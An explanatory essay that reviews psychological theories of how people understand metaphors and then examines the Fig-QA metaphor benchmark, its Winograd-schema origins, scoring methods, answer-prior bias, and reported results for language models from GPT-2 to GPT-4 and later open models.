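In 1990 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed that a metaphor is a statement about category membership rather than a comparison. On their account, "My lawyer is a shark" means what its grammar suggests, that the lawyer belongs to a category. "Shark" names both the fish and a wider category of vicious, predatory beings, of which the fish is an outstanding example. The reader attributes the properties of the wider category to the lawyer, without having to pair parts of a lawyer's life with parts of a shark's.

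Treating a metaphor as a statement about category membership explains several things that adding up shared features does not. "A shark is my lawyer" sounds wrong, as does "A tool is a mallet", because category membership runs in one direction. A metaphor can tell the reader something new because members of a category inherit its properties. The account also excludes irrelevant similarities. Lawyers and sharks are both alive, but being alive isn't what makes something a shark in the wider sense.

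The reader of a conventional metaphor retrieves a category that the word already names, while the reader of a novel one has to create the category, much as people can make up the category of things to take on a camping trip. The theory therefore allows that novel metaphors may take more effort, but it doesn't predict a different kind of process. A metaphor that carries over one attribute is an easy case for the theory because any property can define a category, such as tall things in the giraffe metaphor.

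Bowdle and Gentner object that the source alone often doesn't determine a category. "A child is a snowflake" means that each child is unique, while "Youth is a snowflake" means that youth doesn't last, so a reader can't know which category to build from "snowflake" before taking in the target. In 1997 Glucksberg, McGlone and Manfredi answered that the target supplies the dimensions that matter while the source supplies candidate categories. Bowdle and Gentner reply that a snowflake belongs to too many possible categories, including delicate things, white things and things that fall gently, for a reader to keep them all in mind. They assume that the reader must create the categories before checking them against the target, and a defender could say that the target limits which ones come to mind.

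*Categories and Similarities* argues that it is circular to explain metaphor comprehension by a shared property or category, because a reader can recognise a property as common to both things, or construct a category that covers both, only after understanding the metaphor. *The class-inclusion theory of metaphor* (2011) accepts that such categories can be constructed for a large number of metaphors but still finds them inadequate. Structure-mapping theory avoids part of the circularity because its matching starts from the form of the predicates and requires no prior idea of what the metaphor means. However, this works only if the predicates already match, and the Socrates example suggests that finding matching predicates can be most of the work of interpretation.

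For some metaphors, the two theories disagree less than they seem to. "Predatory" seems to be an attribute of a shark, but a predator has to prey on something, so one could also write PREYS ON(shark, fish) and PREYS ON(lawyer, client). The reader then maps a relation and pairs clients with fish, instead of carrying over a single attribute. Gentner notes that logic allows either form, since any relation can be rewritten as an attribute, and that the right choice is the one that matches how people think of the situation. So we can't tell from the sentence alone whether its interpretation is relational. The evidence has to come from people, for instance from whether a reader of the shark sentence draws any conclusion about the clients.

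Some timing evidence favours comparison over category inclusion. If category inclusion is right, source and target play different roles from the start, so a reversed metaphor should never seem meaningful. In a 2004 study by Wolff and Gentner, people who had to answer within 1,200 milliseconds accepted reversed metaphors as meaningful, but people with enough time to process the sentences fully did not. This fits the idea that people first align source and target without regard to direction, then draw inferences from source to target. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people in a hurry accept any sentence whose words seem to go together.

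### The career of metaphor

Bowdle and Gentner proposed that the comparison theory is right about new metaphors and the category theory about conventional ones. Someone reading "An obsession is a tumor" for the first time compares obsessions with tumours and aligns their relations. This reveals what the two have in common, perhaps that both grow inside a person and do harm. If writers also call doubts and grudges tumours, and readers arrive at the same abstraction each time, the word acquires that abstraction as a second meaning. Readers can then understand a new metaphor by placing its target in that category. "Roadblock", for example, once meant only a barrier across a road and now also means any obstacle to a goal.

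According to this theory, readers can understand novel metaphors only by comparison. They can understand conventional metaphors by comparison or categorisation, and usually categorise because it is faster. Bowdle and Gentner predict that readers will usually continue to understand metaphors by comparison if they carry over only attributes. "The sun is a tangerine" conveys that the sun is round and orange, but no principle connects the two attributes, so English is unlikely to develop a sense of "tangerine" for round orange things. However, Gentner had earlier given "giraffe" as a conventional source that carries over a single attribute, so a word can evidently take on such a use when the attribute is striking enough.

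To test the theory, Bowdle and Gentner used the fact that "X is Y" has the grammar of a categorisation, while "X is like Y" has the grammar of a comparison. They had raters judge how established each source's figurative meaning was, then selected 16 novel statements, such as "Friendship is (like) wine", and 16 conventional ones, such as "Faith is (like) an anchor". In the first experiment, 16 undergraduates saw each statement in both forms and marked on a ten-point scale which form seemed more natural. Higher scores mean a preference for "X is Y".

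| Type of statement | Mean preference for "X is Y" |
|---|---|
| Literal comparison ("Tape is like glue") | 2.72 |
| Novel figurative | 2.81 |
| Conventional figurative | 4.35 |
| Literal categorisation ("Pepper is a spice") | 8.99 |

Participants treated novel figurative statements almost exactly like literal comparisons, as the theory predicts. Their ratings of conventional statements were closer to categorisation but still below the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards "like" for these too.

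In the second experiment, 32 undergraduates pressed a key as soon as they understood a statement and then typed their interpretation. On average, they understood novel statements faster as similes (2,871 milliseconds) than as metaphors (3,245 milliseconds), but conventional statements faster as metaphors (2,063 milliseconds) than as similes (2,257 milliseconds). Length can't explain why the novel similes were faster, because "like" makes them one word longer. The reversal matters most for the theory, but the advantage for conventional metaphors was statistically reliable only across participants, not across statements, so it might not hold for other statements.

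Supporters of category inclusion can argue that aptness explains the results, because people prefer "like" whenever a comparison isn't very good. A further 32 people did rate the novel statements as less apt. Bowdle and Gentner found almost no correlation between the aptness of the novel statements and the speed advantage of the simile form (r = −0.13), but with 16 statements they could easily have missed a moderate one. Their stronger evidence is that people preferred "like" more for the more apt novel statements (r = −0.65), the opposite of what the aptness explanation predicts.

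In their typed interpretations, participants sometimes applied a description to both things in the statement, as in "Both obsessions and tumors grow inside you", which suggests that they were comparing them. They did this more often for novel statements (31% of metaphors and 36% of similes) than for conventional ones (22% and 26%). The theory also predicted a clear gap between conventional metaphors and conventional similes, but that difference wasn't reliable.

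The third experiment tried to reproduce a metaphor's career within minutes. Participants read that an acrobat is like a butterfly and that a figure skater is like a butterfly, then completed a third simile of the same kind themselves. Bowdle and Gentner expected this to make participants readier to accept "A ballerina is a butterfly", and they report that the preference did shift towards the metaphor form. This is the most direct evidence that repeated comparison produces the category, since everyday familiarity with a word could have many sources. But the wording people find natural is only indirect evidence of how they understand it.

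### Adjusting the meaning of a word

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, the founders of relevance theory, think that metaphor needs no special mechanism. In *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors* (2008), they put it on a continuum with exaggeration and ordinary loose talk. People who say that their bath water is boiling don't mean that it is 100°C, and hearers interpret "boiling" loosely without noticing. On their account, hearers adjust the meanings of words to reach, with the least effort, an interpretation that makes the remark worth saying. In "Robert is a bulldozer", "bulldozer" expresses a temporary concept that covers people who push ahead regardless of others.

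On this pragmatic account, hearers interpret novel and conventional metaphors by the same process, but with different amounts of effort. If they adjust a word in the same way often enough, the adjusted meaning becomes one of its ordinary senses, and they only have to select it. A metaphor that carries over one attribute is close to the standard case, because the hearer broadens "giraffe" to include tall people without having to work out the parts of a second domain. Interpretation also depends heavily on context, so the account fits the case of the owner who praises an old computer by calling it a turtle. Theories that start from a sentence by itself explain less of that case.

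The pragmatic account has to explain why calling Robert a bulldozer implies that he disregards other people, since bulldozers themselves only move earth. Its defenders say that the hearer infers the disregard from what a person who behaved in that way would be like. A supporter of structure mapping would say that this inference is itself a mapping, in which earth corresponds to other people's objections and the force directed by the driver corresponds to Robert's will. The two accounts predict different behaviour only when the hearer can use these correspondences to interpret something further. If someone adds that Robert has run out of fuel, a hearer with a mapping knows straight away what fuel corresponds to, while a hearer who has only adjusted the meaning of "bulldozer" has to start again.

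### Reasoning ability and knowledge of words

If interpreting metaphors depends on aligning relations, people who reason better about relations should be better at it. If it depends on choosing among the meanings and associations of words, verbal knowledge should matter more. Dušan Stamenković, Nicholas Ichien and Keith Holyoak used this reasoning in a series of studies with college students, published in 2019.

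They measured fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person finds the rule that relates the shapes and picks the one that completes the grid. The test uses no words, so vocabulary helps little. They measured verbal knowledge by asking the students how two concepts are alike. The students then interpreted metaphors that ranged from simple sentences to lines from literature.

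Verbal knowledge predicted success across a broad range of metaphors. Fluid reasoning contributed separately and mattered more for the complex literary metaphors. In a 2020 follow-up, the same researchers presented literary metaphors alone, in a passage supporting the figurative reading, or in one supporting a literal reading. Both abilities again contributed separately. The passage supporting the figurative reading improved comprehension and increased the contribution of verbal knowledge, which suggests that people rely more on fitting meanings together when the context is helpful.

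These findings don't prove that readers map relations in literary metaphors. Raven's test predicts performance on many difficult tasks, and literary metaphors are more difficult, so the link between them could reflect general ability. The verbal test is also similar to the task it predicts, since explaining how two concepts are alike is a large part of explaining a metaphor. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with a theory that every metaphor requires the same amount of relational reasoning.

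In a 2018 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Holyoak and Stamenković compared the analogy and category accounts with conceptual metaphor theory. They concluded that no single account fits all the evidence, and that analogical reasoning is most plausible for novel and complex metaphors, while people can understand simpler ones by combining the meanings of the words.

### Which metaphors need a mapping

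Readers will misinterpret some metaphors unless they map relations between domains. A reader who carries over only attributes from Housman's terrier and rat will conclude that poets are small and bark and that poetry is vermin. The interpretation depends on how the terrier relates to the rat, which no list of the terrier's properties supplies. The kindergarten sentence also requires mapping relations, as does the midwife metaphor, at least if the reader is to understand that the students already had the ideas.

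Sentences at the other end name the property or make one property obvious. To interpret "The meteor was as bright as coal", a reader needs to find a position on a scale of brightness, which applies to both objects in the same sense. For "The sun is a tangerine", the reader needs colour and shape. In the plywood sentence, a board and a commitment are sturdy in different senses, but English already has a figurative sense of "sturdy" for commitments. Today's reader therefore doesn't have to connect wood with character, and only has to find plywood's place on the scale. "The computer is a turtle" is similar, since "slow" already applies to both animals and machines.

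Conventional metaphors with relational content, such as "my job is a jail", fall between these. The first person to call a job a jail had to see the relation between prisoner and prison, but a reader now can retrieve the stored meaning "unpleasant and confining". If the speaker goes on to mention parole, retrieval is no longer enough, and the reader has to work out what in the job corresponds to early release.

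How much mapping a metaphor needs also depends on the reader's task. To choose between "electrons go round the nucleus" and "electrons don't go round the nucleus", a reader of the solar system sentence needs to carry over at most one relation, and might only need to know that "solar system" and "orbit" go together. To explain what would happen to the electron if the attraction weakened, the reader needs to carry over how force, distance and motion depend on one another.

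## How does a Winograd-style metaphor test work, and what did it first show?

On a test with only two answers, a program can sometimes pick the right one through a loose association between words, such as "solar system" and "orbit". Fig-QA's defence against this comes from the Winograd schema, an older test about pronouns.

### The original schema

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards deception, because the program has to invent details such as its height and parents, and that two judges can disagree about the same conversation. Their test consists of questions with one obvious answer. For example, given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the program must say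 what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, each with a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two things. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", paired with the same sentence ending in "too small". Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase, and Levesque and colleagues call the word that makes this difference the special word. The grammar allows either reading, so the reader has to know that an object only fits into a container larger than itself.

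The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1970 doctoral thesis contained a sentence about city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. According to Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Winograd was making a point about translation. French uses "ils" for the councilmen and "elles" for the women, so a translator has to work out whom "they" refers to. Winograd later changed the women to demonstrators, which made the sentence clearer but lost the point about French.

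Suppose a program always takes a pronoun to mean the nearest noun before it. It answers "the suitcase" both times, so it is right about "small" and wrong about "big". Any other rule that ignores the special word also gives the same answer twice and is right once. A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so on average such a rule is right half the time. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give this as the advantage of schemas over ordinary sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

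Pairing doesn't help if the special word alone reveals the answer. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", replacing "pregnant" with "carcinogenic" reverses the answer. But only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could match those words and ignore the rest. In another faulty schema, a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, or so slow. Either vehicle can go fast, but racecars are much more strongly associated with speed, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that simple statistics from a large collection of text wouldn't reveal the answer.

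The pairing keeps the shared words from giving away the answer, but the special word still can unless the schema is written carefully. Davis wrote only about three schemas an hour, and some schemas still had this flaw. Trichelair and colleagues judged in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection were easy to solve from word associations. In one of these, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or, in the paired version, removed. People often talk of repairing roofs and seldom of repairing trees.

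### How language models came to solve the schemas

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions from published texts, and the best got 58% right. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) got better results from language models that had no training on schemas. They put each candidate in the pronoun's place, so that one sentence ended "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big", and chose the sentence to which the models gave the higher probability. With 14 models combined, they got 63.7% of the 273 sentences right, compared with a previous best of 52.8%.

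Trinh and Le also found that their results depended on which words' probabilities they counted. The probability of the whole sentence includes that of the candidate noun, which the model assigns before it reaches "too big", so a noun can win merely because it is more expected. When Trinh and Le counted only the words after the candidate, one model's score rose from 53.8% to 56.4%. The gain was small, but similar difficulties arose on a larger scale when researchers tested models on metaphors.

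Larger gains came from fine-tuning. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 questions in the style of the schemas. In November 2019 they reported that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, answered 90.1% of the original 273 sentences correctly after training on these questions. People had scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three people who proposed the challenge in 2012, accepted that the models had beaten it but not that they had acquired common sense. The proposers had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it, but Kocijan and colleagues came to think that a model could resolve them with patterns learned from huge amounts of text. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one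 narrow kind of sentence. The conclusion about common sense applies to the models of 2022, but anyone using a metaphor test can make the proposers' mistake. People may interpret "The computer is a turtle" by recalling facts about turtles, but a program that gives the same answer need not have done so.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for ways to tell the difference. One of their proposals was to score a whole group of similar sentences by its worst result:

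group score = min (score of sentence 1, score of sentence 2, …)

A schema counts as correct only when the model gets both of its sentences right. Random guessing would get about half of the sentences right and a quarter of the pairs. RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, got 89.71% of the original sentences right and 79.41% of the pairs. That drop is about what one would expect if the model's mistakes fell at random, since 0.897 × 0.897 is about 0.80.

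Elazar and colleagues also deleted the two candidate nouns from each sentence, which left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". People shouldn't be able to answer from a fragment like that, but RoBERTa still got 40.35% of the pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. It must have used clues other than the relative sizes of trophies and suitcases. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the trophy sentence, which is a famous example.

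They also tested models with no training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, blanked out the special word and had the model choose between "large" and "small" to complete "because the trophy is too" and "because the brown suitcase is too". On WinoGrande, the best of six models got 58.68% of the single items right but only 20.83% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance on pairs if it tends to give the same answer twice. For example, a model that always finds "large" more probable than "small" will get only one item in the trophy pair right.

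### From pronouns to metaphors

In 2022 Liu and colleagues adapted the paired format to metaphor. The two sentences in each pair, such as the oak and plywood sentences, share the same two answers. The model has to decide which answer follows from each sentence, and there is usually no ambiguous pronoun to resolve.

Workers in the United States wrote the sentences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker wrote three pairs at a time, for 33 cents a pair. The form had one box for the shared beginning, two for the metaphorical endings and two for the literal meanings. The instructions asked for unusual metaphors and required the two sentences to have opposite or very different meanings. The form also showed three random words linked to the conceptual metaphors that Lakoff and Johnson had described, in case workers ran out of ideas. Liu and colleagues later invited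 some of the best workers back to write more training examples.

The workers produced 13,324 sentences with interpretations, and Liu and colleagues kept 10,256 of them. They removed sentences that made no sense ("He was resourceful like toilet paper"), sentences with errors that made them unintelligible, and pairs that didn't follow the format. In one such pair, an attack was as weak as a feather in one sentence and as weak as a breeze in the other. Both mean that the attack was useless, so the same answer would be right for both. Three of the researchers split the checking, with one person deciding whether to keep each sentence. The team set aside 1,146 sentences for the final test, 1,094 for development and up to 8,016 for training.

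Fig-QA keeps the pairing of the original schemas but drops the requirement that the special word not reveal the answer by itself. Levesque and colleagues rejected their racecar sentence because racecars are associated with speed, but Fig-QA allows "The computer is a race car", which depends on that association. A metaphor test could hardly avoid such associations, since a source unrelated to speed couldn't suggest that a computer was fast. The last word can therefore still reveal the answer, as with oak and plywood.

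The answers also decide which aspect of the source matters. For the man who hustles like a billionaire's son, the paired sentence is "He hustles like rent was due three days ago", so the answers concern how hard he works. Liu and colleagues point out that if the other sentence compared him to a single mother with three jobs, the answers could be that he uses his contacts and that he works extremely long hours, which would change the correct answer for the billionaire's son. A fixed choice makes marking easy and avoids arguments about which reading is best.

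### Scoring the answers

A language model that predicts the next word can take the test without any instructions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two metaphorical sentences, and y₁ and y₂ their correct interpretations. P(x₁, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the first sentence followed by its interpretation. The forward score compares the two interpretations of one metaphor:

P(y₁ | x₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₁, y₂))

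The model gets the item right if this score is above one half. The paper's formula has a misprint that puts P(x₁, y₁) in the denominator twice, which would make every score exactly one half.

The backward score fixes the interpretation and compares the two metaphors:

P(x₁ | y₁) = P(x₁, y₁) / (P(x₁, y₁) + P(x₂, y₁))

As their correction for length, Liu and colleagues used the average probability per token in place of the probability of the whole passage.

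The same model can look good on one score and bad on the other. Suppose a model assigns these invented values to the four combinations of sentence and answer, where a higher value means a more probable passage.

| | "She was committed" | "She was uncommitted" |
|---|---|---|
| "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" | 6 | 2 |
| "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood" | 5 | 3 |

The forward score for "committed" is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75 after the oak sentence and 5/(5 + 3) = 0.625 after the plywood sentence. The model chooses "committed" both times, so it is right about oak and wrong about plywood. Its accuracy is 50%, and its paired accuracy (the share of pairs in which it gets both items right) is 0%.

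Both backward choices are right. The oak sentence beats the plywood sentence by 6 to 5 for "She was committed", and plywood beats oak by 3 to 2 for "She was uncommitted". The model treats plywood as a weaker sign of commitment than oak, since changing oak to plywood lowers the forward score for "committed" from 0.75 to 0.625. But this drop is too small to change the forward choice.

This doesn't make the backward score the better measure, because it depends on how common the metaphor's own words are, just as the forward score depends on how common the answer's words are. If sentences about plywood were four times less probable in general, the bottom row would be 1.25 and 0.75. The forward scores would stay the same, but the oak sentence would win both backward comparisons, and the model would get only one of them right.

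### The answer prior

The answer prior is the probability a model gives an answer before it takes the metaphor into account. In the invented example, "She was committed" has a total of 11 out of 16 and "She was uncommitted" has 5, so the model starts out favouring "committed", perhaps because people use that word more often.

Paired accuracy separates a model that follows its answer prior from one that guesses, although both get 50% of single items right. The guesser has a one in two chance on each half, so it gets both right in 25% of pairs. The model that follows its prior gives the same answer to both halves, so it never gets a pair right. A paired accuracy below 25% is therefore a sign that the model is biased towards giving the same answer twice.

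Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the general problem in multiple-choice tests. A language model spreads its probability over all possible continuations, including different wordings of the same answer. When asked "What is the most populous nation in North America?", GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada", but it chooses "Canada" if "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". The rare phrase gets little probability because most of the probability for that answer goes to the country's usual names, which aren't among the options.

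Their remedy is to divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral text:

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)

For a question such as "The bar closed because", the neutral text is "because". The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. In the plywood example, the column totals give a rough estimate of each answer's prior probability, 11/16 for "committed" and 5/16 for "uncommitted". After the plywood sentence, the corrected scores are 0.625/0.6875 = 0.91 for "committed" and 0.375/0.3125 = 1.2 for "uncommitted", so the model now chooses correctly. After the oak sentence, they are 1.09 and 0.8, so the model still correctly chooses "committed".

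The correction helps on some tests and hurts on others. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. Liu and colleagues corrected their Fig-QA scores for length but not for the answer prior, so their zero-shot results may understate what the models had learned about the metaphors.

### The results of 2022

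Liu and colleagues gave the test to ten volunteers, mostly graduate students, without showing them any examples. Half were not native English speakers. The volunteers got 94.42% of the items right, and 95.39% of the items on which they felt confident. The table compares their scores with the models' scores. The fine-tuned scores are from models trained on the larger of two training sets.

| | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) |
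|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.93 | 62.65 | 8.7 |
| GPT-neo 1.3B | 56.89 | 72.00 | 15.1 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 59.08 | 73.56 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 62.91 | 77.31 | 14.4 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 65.35 | 81.94 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 68.41 | not tested | – |
| BERT | 58.14 | 85.69 | 27.6 |
| RoBERTa | 66.18 | 90.32 | 24.1 |
| People | 94.42 | – | – |

Among the four GPT-3 models, each larger one did better. But the largest, Davinci, was still 26 points behind people, a gap that GPT-4 and later models have largely closed. Adding "that is to say" between the metaphor and the answer raised the GPT scores by only one or two points, and putting solved examples before the question generally didn't help. On *MiQA*, another two-choice metaphor test from later in 2022, small models were at chance and very large ones were close to human level. So in 2022 larger models did much better, but how close the largest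 came to people depended on the test.

Liu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on WinoGrande before testing them on metaphors, so the two models' figures in the zero-shot column aren't zero-shot in the usual sense. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the original Winograd schemas, but it scored only 66.18% on the metaphors. Training on general collections of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other gave almost the same result, 66.32%, when the model had to choose between the two answers. Success with paired pronoun sentences evidently didn't carry over very far to paired metaphors.

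After training on Fig-QA, RoBERTa scored within about four points of people. It also beat the much larger GPT-3 Curie, but Liu and colleagues admit that the comparison was unfair. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to pick the correct answer from the two, while the GPT models were trained only on sentences with their correct answers. RoBERTa may also have learned the test writers' habits, since the same group of workers probably wrote many of the training and test sentences.

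### Both halves of a pair

People got both halves right in 89.7% of pairs, and fine-tuned RoBERTa did so in 80.4%. Both figures are close to the square of the accuracy on single items, which is what random mistakes would produce. Tested zero-shot, GPT-3 Curie got 17.4% of pairs right, GPT-neo 10.3% and GPT-2 6.63%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning raised Curie to 50.0%.

The low scores can't all be taken at face value. A model that gets both halves right in 17.4% of pairs can get at most one half right in each of the other 82.6%, so its accuracy on single items can be no higher than 17.4 + 41.3 = 58.7%. Liu and colleagues report 65.35% for Curie, and the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-neo exceed the same limit by smaller margins. The researchers may have calculated the paired results from the backward scores, since zero-shot Curie's backward accuracy was 58.46% and those of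 the other two models also fit. If so, the paired results partly reflect how common the metaphors' own words are. The gap between people and zero-shot models is too large to be in doubt, but the exact figure of 17.4% deserves little weight.

Liu and colleagues found better evidence that the answer prior affected the forward choices. They measured how closely a model's forward score for an answer followed the probability of the same answer with no metaphor before it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

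| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GPT-neo | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

A model that interpreted every metaphor correctly and with confidence would have a correlation near zero, because each answer is right for one half of its pair and wrong for the other. The models' correlations were far from zero, and even fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-neo followed the answer prior closely. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often relied solely on the probability of the answers, whatever the metaphor. The correlations don't quite establish this, because the model in the invented example would also show a strong correlation, although its scores shift in the right direction when oak becomes plywood. A model that ignored the metaphor would also get exactly half of each pair right, so its accuracy would be 50%, not the 65% or 68% found in the zero-shot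 tests.

### Where people and models went wrong

The format encourages workers to write "sarcastic" comparisons like the ones that misled both people and models, such as "the girl was as bubbly as still water". A worker who has written "The girl was as bubbly as" and needs two opposite meanings can end one sentence with something bubbly, but has to end the other with something that isn't. "The meteor was as bright as coal" and the plywood sentence follow the same pattern. Fig-QA therefore probably contains more ironic comparisons than ordinary English does. They are useful for catching a model that relies on the adjective alone, but the average score on the whole test is a poor guide to how well a model would handle the metaphors in a newspaper.

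People and models tended to make different mistakes. The volunteers made 64 errors, often on sentences with rare words or unfamiliar cultural references. Fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie made only 13 of the same errors, along with many that people would be unlikely to make. For example, it took "The ball is a big red sun" to mean that the ball was small.

Liu and colleagues also compared accuracy on the kinds of everyday knowledge the sentences require. Fine-tuned RoBERTa was less accurate than people on all of them.

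| Kind of knowledge | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (%) | People (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 94.08 | 96.45 | 2.4 |
| Objects | 91.20 | 95.41 | 4.2 |
| Social | 89.56 | 93.99 | 4.4 |
| Cultural | 83.68 | 90.00 | 6.3 |

The order is the same for both, with visual sentences the easiest and cultural ones the hardest. The gap is widest for cultural sentences, but there are only about 190 of them, so 6.3 points comes to twelve answers. On the visual sentences the difference is four answers. The American focus of the cultural sentences may also have been a handicap for some of the volunteers. (The paper's GPT-3 figures by kind of knowledge are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. Zero-shot Curie has at least 71% in every category, but 65.35% overall.)

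Fine-tuning helped least with cultural knowledge. GPT-neo gained 17 points on visual sentences, about 13 or 14 on social and object sentences, and 8 on cultural ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that cultural facts are largely unrelated, so learning some of them doesn't help with others. Elazar and colleagues had made a similar argument about common sense in general. A training question may teach a model that steel is hard, but is unlikely to teach it anything about styrofoam. On this view, a model has to get most of its world knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it what kind of answer the test requires.

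### Interpretations in the model's own words

Because answer choices supply possible interpretations, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3 Davinci interpret about a tenth of the test sentences without any choices. They gave it each metaphor followed by "That is to say," and collected four completions. Three of the researchers then judged the first sentence of each completion, accepting any reasonable interpretation, even if it differed from the crowdworker's.

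Davinci interpreted the metaphor correctly in 50.8% of its completions. Some of the others repeated the metaphor, as when it explained "The sadness of her death was a flea" by saying that it was a flea that was a sadness. Excluding these restatements, 63.9% of its interpretations were correct, which implies that restatements made up about a fifth of all completions. Other completions misread the metaphor. Davinci took "He's got the swimming ability of a pack of dolphins" to mean that he could not swim, and it described a man whose temper was a marshmallow as quick to anger and hard to calm down.

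The judges agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.56), so the percentages are approximate. At least one of the four completions was correct for 78.1% of the metaphors, but all four were correct for only 19.3%. In 37.7% of cases the completions contradicted one another. Davinci could often interpret a metaphor correctly, but it produced wrong interpretations of the same sentence nearly as readily.

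## Do high scores show that models use the metaphor?

In 2022, the best zero-shot score on Fig-QA was 68.41%, from GPT-3 Davinci. A year later, *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) reported that GPT-4 chose the right interpretation for 91.27% of the same 1,146 test sentences. Without any training on Fig-QA, GPT-4 scored slightly higher than fine-tuned RoBERTa (90.32%) and about three points lower than people (94.42%).

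The 23-point rise over Davinci has several possible causes. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to whole passages, so an answer could win because its wording was common. Ichien and colleagues put both interpretations into the prompt, labelled A and B, and asked which was better. The model could then compare them directly, and it mattered much less how common each one's wording was. GPT-4 was also far larger than Davinci, and OpenAI had trained it with human feedback to give replies that people rate highly. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the rise came from better interpretation and how much from a better way of asking.

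A direct question also lets a model reject both answers, which it can't do when researchers only compare probabilities. On 3.35% of the items, GPT-4 replied that neither option was a direct interpretation, and Ichien and colleagues counted these replies as errors. Without those items, its score would be 94.4%, the same as people's. But the items it declined may have been harder than average, so its accuracy on a forced choice would probably be between its reported score and 94.4%.

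Ichien and colleagues report accuracy on single items, but GPT-4's score also limits how many pairs it can have got wrong. The test has 573 pairs, and GPT-4 missed about 100 items. Even if every miss fell in a different pair, it got both halves right in at least about 473 pairs, or 82.5%. A model that followed its answer prior would never get both halves right, so GPT-4 must have used the words that differ within a pair, such as "oak" and "plywood", though perhaps only through loose associations.

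Researchers don't seem to have published Fig-QA scores for the leading models of late 2026. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) report the newest results based on the test, for eight open models from 2023 and 2024. They had ChatGPT shorten items from Fig-QA's smaller training set to the form "The X is a Y", which left 130 items. The models saw four solved examples and then judged whether a given interpretation was apt. Accuracy ranged from 69.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 86.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These scores are below GPT-4's, but the shortened sentences may be harder. For example, "The bear was the size of a whale after eating a smaller whale" became "The bear is a whale", which no longer mentions size.

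Other published studies of metaphor interpretation cover models up to early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger and would probably score even higher. A high score proves that a model interpreted the metaphors only if nothing else could have produced the score.

### Replacing the metaphor with a literal sentence

A researcher can rewrite "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood" as a literal sentence with the same meaning and leave the rest of the test item unchanged. If the metaphor makes the item hard, a model should do better on the literal version. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) ran this control with seven open models on five collections of English sentence pairs. The models had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first.

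One of the collections was Fig-QA, in which each of 1,094 sentences appeared once with the right interpretation and once with the wrong one. The model judged one interpretation at a time and couldn't compare the two, so its scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's. Researchers built three others, Figurative-NLI, IMPLI and *FLUTE* (2022), largely by changing words in existing sentences. In Figurative-NLI, for example, "The company released him after many years of service" is paired with a version that replaces "released" with "fired", which follows from the original, and one that replaces it with "hired", which doesn't. The fifth collection, Meta4XNLI, consists of ordinary text in which metaphors happen to occur.

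Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tried five prompts. The longest, which explained the task and gave one example of each answer, worked best overall. They call it a chain-of-thought prompt, but the models could produce only five tokens, too few to reason in writing. The wording made a large difference for small models. On Fig-QA, Llama 3 8B scored 50.18% with a bare yes-or-no question, no better than guessing, and 76.17% with the longest prompt. That gain is larger than the gap between Davinci and GPT-4. Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 85% and 90% with all five prompts.

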